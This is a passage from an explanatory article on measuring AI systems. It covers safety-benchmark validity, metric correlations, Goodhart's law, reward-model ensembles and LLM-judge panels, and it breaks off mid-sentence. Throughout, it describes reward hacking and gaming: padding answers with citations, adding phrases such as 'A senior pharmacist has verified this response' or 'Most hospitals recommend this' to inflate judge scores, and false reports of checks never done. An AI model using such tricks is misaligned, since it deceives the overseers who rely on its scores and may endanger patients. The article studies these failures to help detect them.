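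*P* = σ( Σ_k *a*_jk (*θ*_ik − *b*_jk) ),

where *θ*_ik is the model's ability on dimension *k* and *b*_jk is the question's difficulty on that dimension. The *discrimination*, *a*_jk, shows how sharply the chance of passing rises with that ability. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The input is a table of passes and failures, and the output is an estimate of every ability, difficulty and discrimination.

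The BBQ question about the gym might have a discrimination of 2 for reasoning and 0.5 for avoiding stereotypes, with both difficulties at zero. A model one unit above average at reasoning and average at avoiding stereotypes would answer it correctly 88% of the time. A model average at reasoning and one unit above average at avoiding stereotypes would do so 62% of the time. If most of BBQ's questions were like this, its total score would mainly rank models by reasoning.

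### What safety benchmarks turn out to measure

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure something other than general capability. It combined each model's results on capability benchmarks into a single score, then compared that score with the model's results on safety benchmarks. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability and training compute. Correlations were high for tests of truthfulness and alignment, among others, and relatively low for tests of bias and calibration. A developer could therefore present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, which is the danger the title refers to.

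A safety score that correlates with capability can still be accurate, since a model that reads leaflets better may well give fewer dangerous answers. But a hospital that already knows how capable two assistants are would learn little from the score, and a developer could not cite a rise in it as evidence that its safety work had succeeded.

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), applies multidimensional item response theory to the results of 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 individual questions. The questions come from 16 benchmarks, six of general reasoning and ten of safety. The analysis didn't use these categories, but it found two main dimensions that matched reasoning and safety, and found them again each time the researchers repeated it. The table shows how five of the benchmarks correlated with each dimension.

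| Benchmark | Intended to test | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmful requests but answering harmless ones | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | −0.21 |

(A latent dimension has no natural direction, and Ai2's safety dimension came out upside down, so the table reverses its signs.)

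Most of the safety benchmarks tracked the safety dimension, but BBQ again behaved like a reasoning test. Desai's team used different models and a different method, so the two studies together are stronger evidence than either alone. Ren and colleagues had found a relatively low correlation between bias tests and capability, perhaps because they used other tests or scored them differently. Models score higher on WMDP when they don't know how to do dangerous things, so more capable models score worse.

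These results describe models released by March 2025. The method also correctly predicted 79% of individual answers it had not seen, compared with 70% for a simpler method that assumed each model would do about as well on every question as on the whole benchmark. But a plain average was slightly better at ranking models on unseen questions. Ai2 adds that someone could misuse the question-level estimates to remove the most informative safety questions, leaving a weaker test that an unsafe model could pass.

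HarmBench's questions about copyright, such as requests for song lyrics, were much less closely related to safety than its other questions, even though the benchmark looks like a clean measure of safety in the table. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) studied HarmBench on its own in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, using 81 AI models' responses to 398 questions. They hid a fifth of the responses, fitted several statistical models to the rest and compared how well each predicted the hidden ones. A statistical model with one dimension of refusal gave the actual outcomes a typical probability of 63%, compared with 77% for one with separate dimensions for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and copyright.

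That overstates the case for three dimensions. A one-dimensional model with an extra parameter for each question reached 72%, so much of the gap came from the first model's simplicity. The remaining difference still suggests that HarmBench's single score combines several tendencies.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), leaves out reasoning benchmarks. In a factor analysis of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks, one factor explained 47% of the variation between models and three explained 77%. The researchers labelled the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

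HarmBench and an over-refusal benchmark were at opposite ends of the refusal strictness scale. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests were worse at answering harmless ones, with correlations of −0.67 to −0.77. Desai and colleagues also found a strong inverse relationship across 53 models. Al Hasan and Biswas had found almost none across 21 models, but the larger samples suggest that models tend to trade one off against the other.

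The contextual-harm factor is less convincing. It groups AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, with a benchmark about health questions. These are the only two of the eight benchmarks that score responses by searching them for fixed phrases, so the factor may reflect their shared scoring method, a problem Campbell and Fiske warned about. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe their factor names as summaries rather than validated constructs.

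Ai2 found one safety dimension, Fonseca Rivera's team found three, and Stewart's team found more than one inside a single benchmark. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the number of distinct things a developer's metrics measure depends on which metrics and models it analyzes. When the data include six reasoning benchmarks, the difference between reasoning and safety dominates, and smaller differences between safety tests become visible only when those benchmarks are removed.

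### Model size as a common cause

Metrics can also correlate because some models are better at almost everything. Suppose the developer's 40 versions range from very small models to very large ones, and grounding and safety each correlate at 0.8 with size. If the two scores correlate at 0.7 with each other, the correlation that remains after allowing for size is

(0.7 − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.17.

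The 0.17 matters more to a developer that has settled on one model size, because the developer can no longer improve both scores by using a larger model.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tried to include model size in the factor model. The data covered 4,395 models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of results for open models, and their scores on 19 puzzle subtasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The average correlation between subtask scores was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicted.

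Kearns's *structured capabilities model* combines two traditions. AI researchers use *scaling laws* to predict a model's performance from its size, but these ignore measurement error. Psychologists' factor models allow for error but ignore size. In the combined version, each capability depends partly on the number of parameters *n*:

*f* = *w* log *n* + *u*, and *x* = *Lf* + *e*,

where *w* shows how fast each capability grows with size and *u* is the part of the capability that size doesn't explain. Kearns also converted the scores so that capabilities affect them along an S-shaped curve, as scaling laws for benchmarks usually assume.

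In an ordinary factor model, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the subtasks shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor had been a proxy for size. But a version with the S-shaped curve and no information about size gave almost the same shares, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve seems to have split the dominant factor. The structured model's three largest factors also still correlated with size.

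Kearns also tested whether the estimated capabilities could predict performance on a subtask left out of the analysis. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing method based on scaling laws. The structured model did better on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single subtask. The thesis shows that a technical assumption, such as whether to fit a straight line or a curve, can change how many capabilities researchers think they have found, but it is weaker evidence that this model has found the right ones.

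### Counting distinct metrics

A developer may want a quick answer to how many different things its metrics measure. If *K* metrics all correlate with each other at *r*, one measure of the effective number is

*K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*²).

Four metrics count as four if they are uncorrelated, but if each pair correlates at 0.8, they count as only 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.64), or about 1.4, where 0.64 is 0.8 squared. Adding more metrics with the same correlation hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 1/0.64, or about 1.6.

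The formula comes from the *eigenvalues* of the correlation matrix, which show how much of the total variation lies along each independent direction. For four metrics correlated at 0.8, the eigenvalues are 3.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Squaring their sum and dividing by the sum of their squares gives 16/11.68, which is again about 1.4. This version also works when the correlations differ. The judge's two scores in the matrix above count as 1.3 metrics, and the pharmacists' two count as 1.8. Kearns's 19 subtasks, with their average correlation of 0.64, count as 2.3 at most. An evaluator can apply the same arithmetic to a rubric's criteria, and dozens of them may count as only a few.

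Noise can inflate this number. Two unreliable graders of the same construct may correlate at only 0.4 and so count as 1.7 metrics, and ten columns of random numbers would count as ten. A high count is therefore evidence that the metrics measure different things only if each metric is reliable and agrees with some other measure of its own construct.

The formula also squares the correlation, so it treats a strong trade-off between two metrics as overlap. For example, refusal of harmful requests and willingness to answer harmless ones have a correlation of −0.77 and count as only 1.3 metrics. But the pair is valuable because of this trade-off. If the developer dropped either metric as redundant, the assistant could game the other by refusing every request or none.

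### From correlations to gaming

All these methods describe how scores vary across existing models. Gaming depends on how scores change when someone starts optimizing for them, which may be quite different. Dell and Rambachan compare this problem to Goodhart's law.

Suppose the judge's grounding score equals true grounding plus a bonus for padding an answer with citations, while the pharmacists score only true grounding. Across the 40 existing versions, true grounding has a standard deviation of 4 points. The padding bonus varies independently, with a standard deviation of only 1 point, because nobody has had a reason to pad. The two scores then correlate at 4/√17, or 0.97. If the developer trains the assistant on the judge's score, and the assistant learns to add enough citations to raise that score by 10 points, the pharmacists' score stays the same. The correlation was accurate for the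 existing versions, but it didn't predict this gap because those versions hardly differed in padding.

Before training, the formula gave a count of 1.03 metrics for the judge and the pharmacists together. A developer might reasonably have stopped paying the pharmacists, which would have removed the only score that could reveal the padding.

Metrics that look unrelated across different companies' models can also be linked when a developer changes a single model. *OPIUM* found this link between harmful compliance and over-refusal. Companies' models differ in many choices about data and training, and those differences can hide a trade-off.

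Metrics can share a loophole even when they measure different constructs. Suppose a judge's scores for grounding and politeness are uncorrelated across the 40 versions, so they count as two metrics. If the judge raises all its scores when an answer ends with "A senior pharmacist has verified this response", an assistant that learns to add that sentence will raise both. The loophole didn't affect the correlations because none of the 40 versions used the sentence. The two phrase-matched benchmarks in Fonseca Rivera's study carry a similar risk, because a model could shift both scores just by rewording its refusals.

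More sophisticated statistics can't fully solve this problem. Truong and Koyejo explain in *AI Measurement Science* (2026) that quite different causal structures can produce the same observed responses. Two scores may correlate because one ability improves both, or because the behaviours behind them affect each other directly. Both explanations can fit existing scores about equally well but predict different results when a developer trains on one of the scores.

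Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis separately for models released before and after October 2024, and their main findings held in both groups. This suggests that ordinary progress in AI doesn't quickly change how benchmarks correlate. The result is less reassuring for a developer that uses its own metrics as training rewards, because this optimizes those particular scores much more strongly than ordinary progress does.

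Such a developer can learn more by editing the assistant's answers and checking how every metric changes. It could add irrelevant citations to 200 answers and see which scores rise, then do the same with longer answers, extra disclaimers or the sentence about the senior pharmacist. If one edit raises both the grounding and safety scores, the two metrics share that weakness, however correlated they were. These tests take little work, but they cover only the tricks that the developer thinks of. Briefly training the assistant on one metric at a time and having the pharmacists score the results takes more work, but it can uncover tricks that nobody anticipated.

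## Several metrics for one construct

A developer that can run four automatic scores for the medical assistant could have four different judges score grounding, or have one judge each for grounding, fidelity, accuracy and safety. Four grounding judges provide *redundancy*, several metrics for the same construct. If one judge overrates padded answers, the other three may not. One judge per construct provides better *coverage*, the share of important constructs that have at least one metric. This set could reveal a missing lithium warning, but it has no second grounding judge to offset the first one's errors.

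A common argument for using many metrics is that many are harder to game than one. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, gives a version of this argument, using the examples of a student who sits several examinations and a scientific result that goes to several reviewers. The evaluators in each example judge much the same thing, so the argument mainly supports using several metrics for the same construct. It gives little reason to think that one metric for each of four constructs will resist gaming, because an assistant that fools the only grounding judge faces no other check on grounding. Even several metrics for the same construct help only if their errors differ.

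### Averaging errors

Suppose each metric equals the goal plus an error, *M* = *G* + *e*, and the goal and the errors are normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A candidate's expected goal value is then its score multiplied by the goal's share of the total variance, as it was when the developer chose among forty versions. A candidate that scores 3 on one metric has an expected goal value of 3 × 1/(1 + 1) = 1.5, so half of its score is expected to come from error.

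If the developer averages *K* metrics whose errors correlate with one another at *ρ*, the average has an error variance of

(1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*) / *K*.

The table applies this formula. An average of 3 on four metrics is harder to reach than a score of 3 on one. For a fairer comparison, the last column gives the results when the developer picks the top scorer from 100 candidates each time.

| Metrics averaged | Correlation between errors | Error variance | Expected goal value at a score of 3 | Expected goal value of the best of 100 |
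|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 1.5 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 2.4 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 1.76 | 1.92 |
| Unlimited | 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.88 | 1.98 |

When errors correlate at 0.6, each one consists of a shared part with a variance of 0.6 and an independent part with a variance of 0.4. Averaging more metrics shrinks the independent part towards zero but leaves the shared part unchanged. Even an average of unlimited such metrics therefore measures the goal less accurately than an average of two metrics with independent errors, which would give an expected goal value of 2.0 at a score of 3.

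The correlation between the metrics' errors matters here, but it is hard to infer from the correlation between their scores. Two grounding judges should give similar scores because both are meant to measure grounding. In the example, errors that correlate at 0.6 produce scores that correlate at 0.8. But a more accurate pair of judges, with independent errors and an error variance of 0.25, would also produce scores that correlate at 0.8. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs a better measure of grounding, such as the pharmacists' scores, to work out each judge's errors and compare them.

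### Independent checks and shared blind spots

Some metrics return a verdict instead of a graded score, and an evaluator can reject a claim if any one check fails it. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, derives a bound for this arrangement. In Su's model, an AI agent earns extra computing resources for each success it reports, so it may gain by reporting successes that didn't happen. Each of *K* checks catches a false report with probability *s*, independently of the others. A false report escapes only if every check misses it, so the share of reports that are both false and undetected is at most

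(1 − *s*)^*K*.

If each check catches 60% of false reports, one check lets 40% through and three independent checks let 6.4% (0.4³) through. The bound also assumes that an agent caught making a false report loses at least as much as it stood to gain.

Now suppose that no check can detect 20% of the false reports, and that each check independently catches 75% of the rest. Each check still catches 60% of all false reports, so a developer testing it alone would see the same result as before. But three checks together now miss 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25³, or about 21%, and adding more checks can't bring this below 20%. For example, if the medical assistant reports that it compared a dose with the patient's drug chart but never opened the chart, three judges that read only its final answer can't detect the false report.

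Gaming makes this worse, because the 20% describes the mix of false reports before anyone optimizes against the checks. If training rewards undetected false reports, the assistant will make more of the kind the checks can't detect, and eventually almost every false report could get past them.

Su acknowledges that the independence assumption fails if an agent can influence which check it faces, and advises evaluators to report where it fails. The paper's simulation does little to test the bound, which concerns redundant checks. When Su replaced a review based on several metrics with one based only on success, the share of false claims barely changed, from 11.5% to 11.7%. But the fuller review had mostly added coverage of other qualities, such as speed and cost, which can't expose a false report, and the simulated audit amounted to a single check.

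### When errors are occasionally enormous

Errors are *heavy-tailed* when very large ones, though uncommon, happen far more often than under a normal distribution, where they are rare enough for an evaluator to ignore. For example, a scoring program might usually be off by about 3 points but misread one answer in a thousand and add 500 points. A developer that scores thousands of answers and keeps the highest-scoring one will almost certainly keep one that the program misread, and that answer's score is useless as a measure of its grounding.

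El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove how much the shape of the errors matters when the errors are independent of the goal:

- If the goal and the errors are both normal, the score becomes less informative among the top candidates, but only very slowly. Stricter selection keeps raising the expected goal value.
- If the goal has a limited range and the errors follow an exponential distribution, stricter selection eventually stops helping but does no harm.
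- If the goal has a limited range and the errors follow a power law, which has a much heavier tail, the score and the goal become negatively correlated among the top candidates. In the paper's calculations, the expected goal value rises at first and then falls back to what random choice would give.

They suggest that when errors follow a power law, a metric that correlates at 0.9 with the goal may be unsafe for selecting a group smaller than about the top half of candidates. They also prove that the goal can get worse without limit if the errors have heavier tails where the goal value is lower, even when the errors average zero at every level of the goal.

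*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies errors that depend on the goal. For normal distributions, it proves that the goal still rises with the score as long as the goal varies more than the error. It also constructs a heavy-tailed example in which large errors tend to go with low goal values, so strict selection drives the expected goal value down to its minimum. Surprisingly, the value falls faster when the tail is somewhat lighter. This is only one example, but gaming could easily produce the same pattern, because the answers that rely most on tricks may be the worst grounded.

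Neither paper proves anything about combining metrics. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's remark about fooling every evaluator at once comes from a list of ideas for future research. There, they also expect averaging to reduce ordinary independent errors but to leave the average as heavy-tailed as the most heavy-tailed metric in it, and they wonder whether picking a random metric for each test would work about as well. Majka and El-Mhamdi likewise leave combined metrics to future work.

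One grader's mistake can distort an average. Suppose four graders give an answer 70, 72, 68 and, because of a misreading, 570. The average is 195, but the median is 71. Medians can protect very well against rare, independent mistakes. If five graders each make a huge error on 1% of answers, at least three must do so on the same answer to corrupt the median, which happens about once in 100,000 answers. But if all five misread the same answers, the median is wrong 1% of the time, as often as a single grader.

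### Reward-model ensembles

Many developers train language models with a *reward model*, which has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers to give higher scores to answers they would prefer. These scores usually have no upper limit, unlike a judge's marks out of 100, so their errors can be very large.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens when someone optimises against one reward model. Collecting human judgements at every step would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by *best-of-n sampling*, which generates *n* answers and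 keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score's gain followed the formula

*d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's usual output. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler, or KL, divergence between the two distributions.) The gain peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and has vanished by *d* = *α*/*β*. The researchers chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data made the problem less severe.

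Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because if they were the only problem, the gold score would rise whenever the proxy score did, as in the averaging example. But a fall doesn't always happen. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimised imperfect rewards in small simulated environments and found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments.

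In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a similar set-up to test an *ensemble*, a group of reward models whose scores they combined. The five members shared a starting model and training data, and differed only in random details of their training. In some experiments the researchers flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They combined the scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the members.

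With best-of-n sampling, the ensembles improved the final gold score over single reward models by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. Taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement prevented the gold score from falling, but with plain averaging it still fell when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the same two methods reduced the fall, and prevented it when the researchers added a small penalty for drifting from the original model. A single reward model needed a drift penalty 20 times as large to prevent the fall, which noticeably reduced performance.

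Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*, which used human preference data to test whether more varied ensembles work better. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each one into five reward models. All 25 reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. But when scoring the same 16 generated answers, they often gave their highest scores to different answers, especially if the reward models came from different language models.

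In one experiment, reward models chose the best of several summaries, and a larger reward model judged whether that choice was better than the original model's summary. The choice won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble of five from the same starting model, and 90% with an ensemble of five from different starting models. However, the larger reward model had learned from the same preference data as the ensembles. PaLM 2, a separate judge that hadn't, revealed more reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

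Even the more varied ensembles shared some errors. During reinforcement learning, an assistant trained to be helpful began to write about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of those in the preference data were lists. Models trained to summarise well wrote summaries twice as long and copied more of the source. Models trained to be factual wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. An assistant that learned to include fewer numbers might leave out the dose a nurse had asked for.

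The ensemble members all scored these changes as improvements, so penalising disagreement would not have helped much. Reward models trained on the same data may disagree about close calls, but they can still make the same mistake about answers unlike any in that data, which optimisation tends to produce. The label noise in Coste's experiments was random, so it probably didn't favour any particular style, whereas human preferences can favour lists or longer summaries.

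*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a result that fits both sets of experiments. Suppose a developer draws reward models independently from one training process and averages them. As the ensemble grows, the result of optimising against it approaches that of optimising against the average reward model the process produces, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* for *n* models. Reward hacking disappears in the limit if that average matches the true reward, but adding more models does not remove a bias they all share.

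Their model of training also shows why shared errors do so much damage. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(*r*/*λ*) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here *r* is the reward and *λ* is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. Suppose the medical assistant pads 5% of its answers with irrelevant citations. Padding adds 2 to the score of any judge that falls for it, and padded answers are otherwise as good as the rest. If the developer trains on the average of four judges, the share of padded answers becomes:

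| Judges that reward padding | *λ* = 1 | *λ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One of four | 8% | 13% |
| All four | 28% | 74% |

Adding more judges that reward padding would leave the bottom row unchanged. The table also shows that averaging shifts training towards tricks that fool all four judges, because a trick that fools only one raises the average score by a quarter as much.

### Panels of judges from different companies

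Reward models in one ensemble usually share their training data, and often their starting model too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether judges from different companies are more likely to make different mistakes. It used nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main experiment, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is much like checking an answer for grounding. Kohli used 1,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people, and treated the most common label as correct.

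The judges' errors correlated at 0.391 on average. The effective number of independent votes is

*K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

This is one divided by the error variance in the averaging example. It uses the correlation between errors, whereas the earlier count of distinct metrics used the squared correlation between scores. With this correlation, no number of judges could provide more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes.

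Kohli estimated that a majority vote of the nine judges would have been right about 94% of the time if their errors had been independent. It was actually right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although a developer would need labelled examples to identify that judge. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, even when they used the correct answers.

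These figures may exaggerate how often judges share errors on clearer questions. Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most annotators didn't choose. But human disagreement explained only 7% to 14% of the lost accuracy in the main experiment, and the panel also had about two effective votes on a different task, choosing the better of two answers. Developers have since released stronger judges, whose errors may be fewer but no more independent.

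*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also finds that the number of votes matters less than whether their errors are independent. With one small model as the judge, accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five, though a judge that is wrong more than half the time is a poor candidate for voting. More importantly for mixed panels, the paper reports that judges from different model families still did not make independent errors when they shared a prompt. Stronger judges were less biased, but even MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

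Judges from different companies can also share the same biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured how susceptible judges were to 12 kinds of bias. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 had low overall rates (10.2% and 11.8%) but higher rates for bandwagon bias (19.5% and 15.1%), which is favouring an answer because it appears to have popular support. An assistant that added "Most hospitals recommend this" to its answers might therefore raise its score from both judges.

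A mixed panel can reduce the biases that differ between model families. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families compare answers from the same four families. After allowing for answer quality, they found that each family's judges favoured their own family's answers by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Other panels gave a different outcome from a panel balanced across families in 18.5% of comparisons. If the medical assistant uses a Llama model, a panel of mostly Llama judges would probably overrate it, and judges from other families would offset some of that advantage.

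*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) gives more direct evidence for panels. It tested every combination of two to five judges built on different models and found that panels reduced average bias in judgements of sentiment and toxicity. Two judges were enough for an improvement, and going beyond three added little. Panels did better still when the judges could also use different prompts and rating scales. This is consistent with Kohli's result, because the judges' opposite biases can cancel even if they share most of their errors about difficult items.

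In a simulation, *BayesJudge* (2026) paired a judge that favours whichever answer comes first with one that favours whichever comes second. The two biases helped a statistical model separate the effect of position from the quality of the answers. Adding a third judge made the estimates slightly worse. Real judges rarely have such opposite biases. A developer can often remove position bias more simply by showing a judge each pair of answers in both orders.

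The developer of the medical assistant would therefore do better to add a different kind of grounding metric than a fifth similar judge. For example, a program could look up every dose in the supplied documents. It could make mistakes, such as misreading units, but extra citations or a confident tone would not affect its results. In the averaging example, adding one metric with independent errors to the four correlated ones, and weighting them well, raises the expected goal value at a score of 3 from 1.76 to about 2.1. Adding an unlimited number of similar metrics would raise it only to 1.88.

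The pharmacists also make different errors from the judges, though both may overlook omissions. Adding more grounding metrics with independent errors would not solve this problem, because even a perfect grounding metric would pass the answer that left out the lithium warning.

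## One metric for each construct, and what stays unmeasured

The developer of the medical assistant adds a fidelity metric to catch the missing lithium warning. They could also add metrics for accuracy, safety and calibration, but some properties would still be unmeasured, such as how quickly a tired nurse can find the dose. Each new metric lets the developer measure one more property, but it also adds a score that the assistant can be optimized for, possibly at the expense of unmeasured properties. Economists studied this problem in employees long before language models existed.

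### Paying for what can be measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to drill the basic skills on the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the opponents can be right even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly.

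In their model, a teacher divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. If measurement is exact, the best bonus for a unit of measured work is

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *d*,

where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of one more unit of measured and unmeasured work, and *d* is how much unmeasured work the teacher gives up for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose both kinds are worth 1. If *d* is 0.5, the bonus should be 0.5, and if *d* is 1, there should be no bonus. But *d* can also be negative. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach pupils to think, the school should pay more than 1, because it gets both.

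Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a builder remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that unmeasured effort, and time spent on one task always reduces the time left for the other, the best contract pays nothing extra for punctuality. The proof assumes the builder is willing to do some work for a fixed wage. The nearest equivalent in a language model is the good behaviour it learned in earlier training, which a new reward can strengthen or displace.

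*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) applies similar reasoning to AI objectives. A person cares about several attributes that compete for limited resources, but includes only some of them in the objective. In the paper's example, the designers of a content recommendation system value four attributes equally: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective because the other two are harder to measure.

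Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 1, diversity and well-being each start at 7, and the system raises revenue and engagement equally. The total of the four attributes climbs from 16 to 20, when each is at 5. The system keeps going because its objective ignores diversity and well-being, and the total falls to 14.1 by the time those two reach zero. The objective's score rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

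Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two main conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete objective eventually makes the person worse off, without limit. Any sufficiently extreme state of the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute the objective omits must be able to fall very low. The theorem describes optimisation carried to its end, and in the example, a designer who stopped early enough would have gained from the incomplete objective.

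They suggest either holding the omitted attributes constant or updating the objective as conditions change. Holding them constant is difficult when nobody has a full list of them. Updating works in their model if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people revise its objective. *RARE* (2026) offers some evidence for updating, from training models to write video scripts. At each of three points in training, the researchers continued from the same checkpoint with either the old list of criteria or a revised one. The revised list led to better scripts on measures that stayed the same throughout.

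### Wang and Huang's model

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, claim that any optimised AI agent will put too little effort into properties that its evaluation omits. They start from five assumptions:

- The quality of an output has at least two properties.
- The evaluation covers fewer properties than matter.
- The model responds to the evaluation.
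- The model has a limited amount of effort, such as computation, to divide among the properties.
- Tools that work together create new properties to evaluate. (Only the claim about tools needs this one.)

The model also assumes that the effort spent on a property improves that property alone, with diminishing returns, and that total value is a weighted sum of the properties. If property *i* has true importance *w* and reward weight *r*, the AI agent behaves as if its importance were

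- *λr* + (1 − *λ*)*w* if the evaluation measures it
- (1 − *λ*)*w* if the evaluation doesn't.

These are the *effective weights*. The number *λ*, between 0 and 1, is the share of the agent's behaviour that the evaluation drives. The rest reflects what the developer really wants, to the extent that the agent has already learned it. Wang and Huang suggest estimating *λ* by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation.

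The *distortion index* is the effective weight divided by the true importance. It equals 1 − *λ* for every unmeasured property and is higher for every measured one. The main proof uses this difference. Suppose the agent gave an unmeasured property more effort than the ideal division would. The agent undervalues that property more than any measured one, so it would have to give the measured properties more than the ideal amount too. Its total effort would then exceed the limit, which is impossible.

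A developer could calculate the index before training by checking how strongly a reward model responds to each property and asking experts how much each matters. The index is useful for ranking risks, but a measured property with an index above 1 doesn't always get too much effort, contrary to what Wang and Huang say. Suppose three properties matter equally, two of them have reward weights of 5 and 1.4, and *λ* is one half. The second property has an index of 1.2, but under the effort rule in the next example it gets only 13% of the effort instead of one third, because the first gets so much.

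The theorem compares the agent's division of effort with an ideal one. Developers usually have to choose between an evaluation with one metric and an evaluation with two, and the theorem doesn't cover that comparison.

### When a second metric helps and when it hurts

Suppose the medical assistant's answers have three properties: grounding, clarity and fidelity. The quality of each is twice the square root of the effort spent on it. Total effort is 1, *λ* is one half, and every metric has a reward weight of 1. The assistant then divides its effort in proportion to the squares of the effective weights.

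If all three properties matter equally and only grounding has a metric, the effective weights are 1 for grounding and 0.5 for each of the other two. Their squares are 1, 0.25 and 0.25, so grounding gets 2/3 of the effort and the other two get 1/6 each. The qualities are 1.63, 0.82 and 0.82, for a total of 3.27. The table repeats the calculation for other sets of metrics, and for a case in which fidelity matters four times as much as each of the others.

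| Properties with a metric | Effort on fidelity (equal importance) | Total value (equal importance) | Effort on fidelity (four times as important) | Total value (four times as important) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 3.46 | 89% | 8.49 |
| Grounding | 17% | 3.27 | 76% | 8.29 |
| Grounding and clarity | 11% | 3.33 | 67% | 8.16 |
| All three | 33% | 3.46 | 76% | 8.36 |

When grounding, fidelity and clarity matter equally, adding a clarity metric cuts fidelity's share of effort from 1/6 to 1/9, but total value still rises from 3.27 to 3.33 because the gain in clarity outweighs the losses in grounding and fidelity. If fidelity matters four times as much as each of the other two, the same addition lowers total value from 8.29 to 8.16. Adding the metric starts to lower total value when fidelity is about 1.5 times as important as each of the others.

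A developer that could use only one metric in the second case should choose fidelity, for a total value of 8.47. Measuring all three properties gives only 8.36, because the reward then gives fidelity no more weight than clarity. Raising fidelity's reward weight to 4 would increase the total to 8.49.

Oddly, the assistant in this model does best with no metrics (top row), because its total effort is fixed and its existing habits already divide that effort correctly. Metrics can therefore only misdirect it. But real developers evaluate and train AI models because the models' existing habits aren't good enough.

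### Do more tools mean less coverage?

Wang and Huang argue that the problem gets worse as agents gain tools. Each tool adds a property to check, such as whether the agent used it correctly, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, *T* tools create at least

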